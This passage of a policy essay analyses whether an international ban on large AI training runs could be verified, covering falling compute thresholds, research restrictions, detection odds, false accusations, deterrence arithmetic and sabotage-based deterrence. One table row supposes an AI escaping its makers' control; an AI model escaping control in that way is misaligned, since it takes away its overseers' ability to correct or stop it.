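On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user concluded that covert projects are easier than Plan A assumes, so its slowdown could not last as long. Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish had said "most" models, so the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Nesov guessed that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that newer methods would reduce this to about 10²⁶. Even if Nesov is right, a site that satellites might only just detect could train the most capable public models. However, these figures leave out the computation used for research, which a covert project would also need unless it could copy the results.

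### Lower limits and restricted research

*The Closing Window* points out that a ban's limit would have to fall along with the computation needed for a dangerous model. If that computation fell threefold each year, a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to drop to 10²⁴ in a little over six years to keep the same abilities out of reach.

MIRI's limit starts lower, at 10²⁴ FLOP, and would reach 10²² FLOP after about four years. Below that level, the draft agreement lets anyone train freely. *The Closing Window* says that if one consumer graphics chip could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible.

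This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as training. If methods improved more slowly, the limits could come down more slowly and covert projects would stay large enough to find. If the compute needed fell 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold, the run in the example would stay above 10,000 H100e for nearly six years instead of two. The argument is sound but incomplete, and a ban that left research unrestricted would probably not last long.

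Alexander thinks that a few easy measures could slow the improvement of chips and methods, but that stopping it completely might need "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general economic slowdown. Alexander would rather use the time a deal provides and finish within a few decades. Plan A adds that forbidding researchers to share ideas would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI systems are. If the United States kept its research from other countries, they might respond by spending more on their own.

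Supporters of restrictions reply that governments already do this for other technologies. The United States has long limited what people may publish about nuclear weapons and military radar, and its Invention Secrecy Act lets it keep patents secret. But those laws protect a government's secrets from foreigners, while an AI agreement would have to stop governments from doing the research, or at least from using it.

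One proposal would place American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories and keep the results from everyone else. That would deny new methods to companies and small states. It wouldn't stop the two most likely cheats, the American and Chinese governments, because both would learn of any breakthrough and either could use it in secret.

A research ban would also be much harder to verify than a limit on training. A few dozen people with a small cluster can test new methods, and a useful result may be short enough to memorise. Inspectors could more easily restrict the large experiments that show whether a method still works at scale. The AI Futures Project wants someone to study how much that would slow progress. If the most important methods depend on scale, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests, a limit on computation would already achieve much of what a research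 ban is meant to achieve. If they don't, a covert project could develop them on a cluster too small for anyone to notice.

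## What are the overall odds of detection, and would they deter a government?

A government is less likely to start a secret AI project if it expects others to find out before the project achieves its goal. Few people have published odds of that happening, and most of the figures are guesses.

### The published estimates

The most explicit estimate comes from a reader discussing Plan A online, who put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70%. The reader assumed that the great powers had already destroyed the machines that make advanced chips, a stricter measure than most proposals include. The reader expected governments that serious about a ban to bomb any project they found.

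The 70% is one person's guess, and the comment gives no reasoning for it. Outsiders discovered the ten weapons programmes at a rate of about 9% a year, and at that rate the chance of detection would take about 13 years to reach 70%. Spies might do much better against an AI project, because rivals would be looking for one from the first day of a ban.

The AI Futures Project has not published overall odds of detection. One of Plan A's authors told readers that outsiders would very likely detect a covert project with 500,000 H100e. The author was more confident that the parties could rule out a covert project by 2040, but only because the scenario assumes better technology by then, including lie detectors, which are not yet reliable.

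The group's most precise estimate is that authorities could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. This is not the probability of catching a cheat, since Plan A assumes that the other 1.5% stays hidden and is used to train military AI. In the follow-up post *Additional Research for Plan A*, the group describes its members' differing intuitions about covert projects and writes that further work could significantly improve its analysis.

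A researcher at MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100 equivalents would escape monitoring, but says nobody knows. A single project with 500,000 could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in two months, while 10,000 would be a serious threat only under a much lower limit, such as MIRI's. The researcher expects the number of unmonitored chips to fall as they wear out, but knows of no good estimate of how long that takes.

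AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic, comparing an unapproved training run to a plane trying to leave a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison works for declared facilities, where inspectors could question staff and examine the hardware. It works less well for hidden facilities, because inspectors wouldn't know they exist.

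### How separate methods combine

Suppose that monitors have four ways to find a covert project: chip records, satellite images, insiders and foreign spies. Each has a 30% chance of exposing the project during its lifetime. If the four are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.3)⁴ = 76%

If all four instead succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 30%, and the extra methods add nothing.

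The true odds are probably somewhere in between, because some projects are harder to find by every method. Suppose half of all covert projects are careful, so that each method has only a 10% chance of finding any one of them, and half are careless, so that each method has a 50% chance. Each method still finds 30% of projects on average. Together, the four methods find 94% of the careless projects but only 34% of the careful ones, or 64% overall. A great power's project would more likely be careful, and small projects are also harder to find by every method.

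However, success with one method can help another. A rumour explained the satellite images of Sverdlovsk, for example. Similarly, a gap in chip records and an unusual power supply might together justify an inspection that neither would justify alone.

Using more detection methods also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of the four methods had a 10% chance of wrongly implicating an honest government, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 34%.

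### How far to trust an accusation

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a particular government is cheating. Monitors detect 80% of real cheats and wrongly accuse 10% of honest governments. In 1,000 such cases, the results would be:

| | Cheating | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 50 | 950 |
| Accused | 40 | 95 |

Only 40 of the 135 accusations, about 30%, would be correct. Sanctions or bombing in response to such an accusation would usually punish an innocent country.

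The chance that an accusation is right depends heavily on how likely cheating seemed beforehand. If it seemed 20% likely, the same evidence would make an accusation right 67% of the time. It's therefore reasonable to be more suspicious of a government that has cheated before, though American analysts took this too far with Iraq in 2003.

A second test would make accusations much more reliable. If monitors accused a government only when two independent tests of this quality agreed, 77% of their accusations would be correct, but they would catch only 64% of cheats instead of 80%. An inspection would be the best second test, if the suspected government allowed one.

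Monitoring equipment inside declared facilities would produce false alarms too. When a site's records don't match, the cause could be cheating, faulty hardware or a software error. A cheating government that can always blame a fault has little to fear from detection, but the agreement will soon collapse if monitors treat every fault as a violation. The parties would need to test the equipment thoroughly to learn how often it fails. They would also have to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive checks that ends in a finding of either error or cheating.

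### When the risk of detection is enough

Detection deters a government that weighs costs and benefits if:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain from cheating

Security engineers use a similar condition for opponents who will cheat only if they can stay hidden. Random checks can deter such an opponent even if each check covers only a small part of its activity, because it has to avoid detection every time.

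Deterrence depends on the government's own estimate of each term. The numbers below are invented, on an arbitrary scale, to show how those estimates change the result.

| What the government believes | Expected gain | Cost of being caught | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI would bring a useful but temporary lead | 10 | 50 | More than 20% |
| AI would bring decisive power, and rivals would respond with sanctions | 100 | 50 | Even 100% is too low |
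| AI would bring decisive power, and rivals would respond with force | 100 | 200 | More than 50% |
| AI would probably escape its makers' control | Below zero | 50 | None |

In the third row, the four methods would deter the government if they were independent (a 76% chance of detection) but not if they all failed together (30%). In the second row, the government would cheat even if it were certain that others would find out.

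False alarms also weaken deterrence, because an honest government risks punishment too. In the earlier example, a government has an 80% chance of being accused if it cheats and a 10% chance if it doesn't, so cheating raises the risk by only 70 percentage points. The deterrence condition should use that difference.

Leaders who believe AI is dangerous expect to gain less from a secret project. Suppose they see an 80% chance that it would bring power worth 100 and a 20% chance that it would cause a disaster worth −400. Their expected gain is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 = 0, so even a small risk of detection should deter them.

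The reader who gave the 70% figure thinks that this fear would probably keep both the United States and China from trying. Another participant in the discussion disagreed, arguing that each country could still gain an advantage by developing AI further than was best for everyone. If both thought AI very dangerous, the participant argued, they would agree on a lower limit and then be tempted to exceed it.

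This second argument seems right, but a project that goes only slightly over the limit would probably gain little, so moderate odds of detection might be enough to deter it. The bigger danger is that leaders disagree about the risk of losing control of AI, because the government least worried about it would expect to gain the most from cheating.

The consequences of being caught can also be very mild. The Soviet Union, for example, at first faced only private protests over its biological weapons. A government that expects similar treatment has little to fear from detection.

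Another approach is to reduce what a government can gain by cheating. Alexander describes Plan A as a deal that each side should find worth signing even if it expects the other to cheat as much as possible. Since lawful projects would have far more chips than a covert one, cheating would bring little advantage for years.

Dismantling the world's chip industry would remove that protection, because a hidden project with 100,000 chips might have more computing power than anyone else. The reader with the 70% figure replied that such a project would still need to build factories, robots and weapons before it could use its AI for conquest, and that others would notice this. Under Plan A, a secret project could connect its AI to robots and data centres that already existed. Both arguments are plausible, and which matters more depends on whether an advanced AI could do serious harm without much new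 equipment.

### The charge that China would cheat

Opponents of a ban often argue that China would sign it and then continue in secret. NIPP, an American defence policy institute, thinks that China gains by slowing everyone else down while trying to speed up its own work. The institute also thinks it is a mistake to count and cap AI like a class of weapons, because AI is a general-purpose technology. That objection is weaker against the proposed bans, because they would count specialised chips and large training runs.

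MIRI responds to the criticism by considering detection and punishment separately. It is optimistic that authorities could find the vast majority of existing chips and nearly all new ones. Its plan for detecting secret research is less developed, and it has not yet precisely defined the research it wants to ban.

MIRI's proposal includes tracking the most important researchers. The leading companies had about 5,000 technical staff at the time of the proposal. A MIRI researcher guesses that progress in AI methods would fall to perhaps a third of its current rate if the top 500 stopped working on them. Governments could also place auditors inside AI companies, much as the American nuclear regulator keeps two inspectors at each power plant.

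This plan depends on human researchers remaining essential. MIRI acknowledges that verification would be harder if AI did the research, and AI already does some of it. Limits on chips would help only partly, because early evidence suggests that about two thirds of recent improvements in AI methods needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. MIRI would therefore also have inspectors check the code of larger training runs for unapproved methods, which would make it hard to test new methods at scale on monitored chips.

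MIRI expects leaders who believe that superintelligence could kill everyone to do almost anything to stop it. It expects them to spend billions on better checks and to threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of any country that refused the checks, an approach MIRI's researcher calls "verification at gunpoint".

This argument's weakness is that it assumes leaders share MIRI's fears. If they all did, few would want to cheat. Verification matters most when some leaders doubt the danger, and those leaders would be the least willing to accept intrusive checks.

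A reader of MIRI's proposal warned that drug cartels, which have plenty of money, might hire AI researchers put out of work by a ban. MIRI replied that governments would treat this like the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, by cracking down on chip smuggling and recruitment. That answer seems reasonable for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP but less so for one of 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Deterrence by sabotage

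Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states could deter each other without a ban. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. In their account, a country that saw a rival about to gain control of superintelligence would sabotage the project before the rival could dominate everyone else. It might begin with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. Knowing this, neither side would try to race ahead. Hendrycks and his co-authors also think that a moratorium would be ineffective without verification or force.

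A country could also use sabotage to punish another for breaking a ban. It would not need the approval of a council on which the accused had a veto, but it would be acting on its own judgement, which could easily be wrong.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a real breakthrough that came from a better method and needed few extra chips. Arnold cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* similarly questions whether great powers would recognise the critical threshold before a rival reached it.

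Arnold also worries that a breakthrough could happen faster than a rival could confirm it, so that waiting for better evidence might mean losing everything. Each side would know the other was thinking this way, which would give both a reason to strike first. Spying could add to the tension, since information that shows how far a rival has got can also help a country catch up.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to such critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. On this view, states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it would be better to agree on measures that make the threats less dangerous. This is a good argument for preparing, but it does not make a state more likely to identify the right target.

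Arnold's objection is weaker under a ban with inspections. Monitors would have chip registers and site visits, and they would only need to find out whether someone was carrying out a large undeclared run, which is easier than judging how close a rival is to superintelligence. However, inspectors could not resolve every suspicion, and a government that acted on an unresolved one would still face the problem Arnold raises.

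### How much certainty to demand

Better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach, according to Daley, who considers a deal under which the United States and China would declare and monitor large training runs. Inspectors who check how a site uses its chips might also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, or which sites do military work. Improved AI would let them infer more from the same data, including data stored for years. The inspected country would therefore restrict what they saw, leaving more doubt about cheating. Opponents at home could use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which would expose more secrets.

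Daley's historical example is a real technique for muffling underground nuclear tests, though nobody knew how well it would work in practice. Opponents of a test ban assumed it would work well, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what would happen to a country caught using it. Opponents of an AI ban could likewise present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that verification is impossible.

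To slow this cycle, Daley would design monitoring systems to reveal as little as possible beyond whether a country is complying. A panel that both sides trust would test claims about cheating, then publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are, but not the methods. Scientists from several countries spent two decades on joint technical work that negotiators later used for the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, although an AI agreement could not wait that long. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) also recommends doing the technical work before an agreement looks politically likely, and avoiding worst-case thinking.

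The deterrence condition supports this advice, because a 60% chance of detection can be enough to deter a government if the punishment is severe. But governments that think a single secret project could dominate or destroy the world will find it hard to accept a 40% chance of missing one. Daley acknowledges that if a large lead in AI would be permanent, the country that is ahead has little reason to accept monitoring at all.

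### Whether a response would come in time

Daley writes that monitors who detect a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model have "information, not a warning". If the chance of detection is 76%, but only half of the discoveries come before the model is finished, the chance of detection in time is 38%. With the numbers for a government that expects decisive power and a forceful response, the expected loss is 0.38 × 200 = 76, which is less than the gain of 100. Later discoveries might not deter such a government, because it would expect to be too powerful to punish by then.

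Past responses have been slow compared with a training run. Even Israel took roughly half a year to bomb Syria's reactor after obtaining photographs from inside, while 300,000 hidden H100e could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about three months. Inspectors would therefore have to check training as it happens and be able to demand access quickly. Daley also proposes that the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and on a range of penalties, such as closer inspection or loss of access to each other's markets. These penalties seem too slow to stop a run in progress, but they might discourage a government from starting one.

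Force would be faster, but attacking the United States or China could start a war between nuclear powers. A rival would also need to find the hidden site. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would have countries deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the other's computing hardware if the deal failed. In principle, a rival could then threaten a cheat's declared data centres, whose locations it would already know. But the threat would be credible only if the rival were prepared to lose its own data centres in return.

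Accusing a government of cheating could also end the agreement and leave every country free to race. Alexander considers the collapse of the deal the biggest risk of moving too slowly under Plan A. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026. A government that values the deal may therefore ignore small violations, which a cheating government could exploit.

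How quickly others must respond depends on the covert project's goal. A single training run near today's frontier might take weeks or months. If the AI Futures Project is right that a small hidden project would need more than a decade to gain decisive power, then discovering it in the third year would be too late to stop its first models but early enough to keep it from gaining that power.

Governments that had stopped their own research would struggle to tell how far a covert project had got. One suggestion is that international authorities run a closely supervised project with about as many chips as a cheat might have, to see what it achieves. A MIRI researcher has mixed feelings about this, because it would show how urgent the threat was but would also mean the authorities were doing the dangerous work the ban was meant to prevent.
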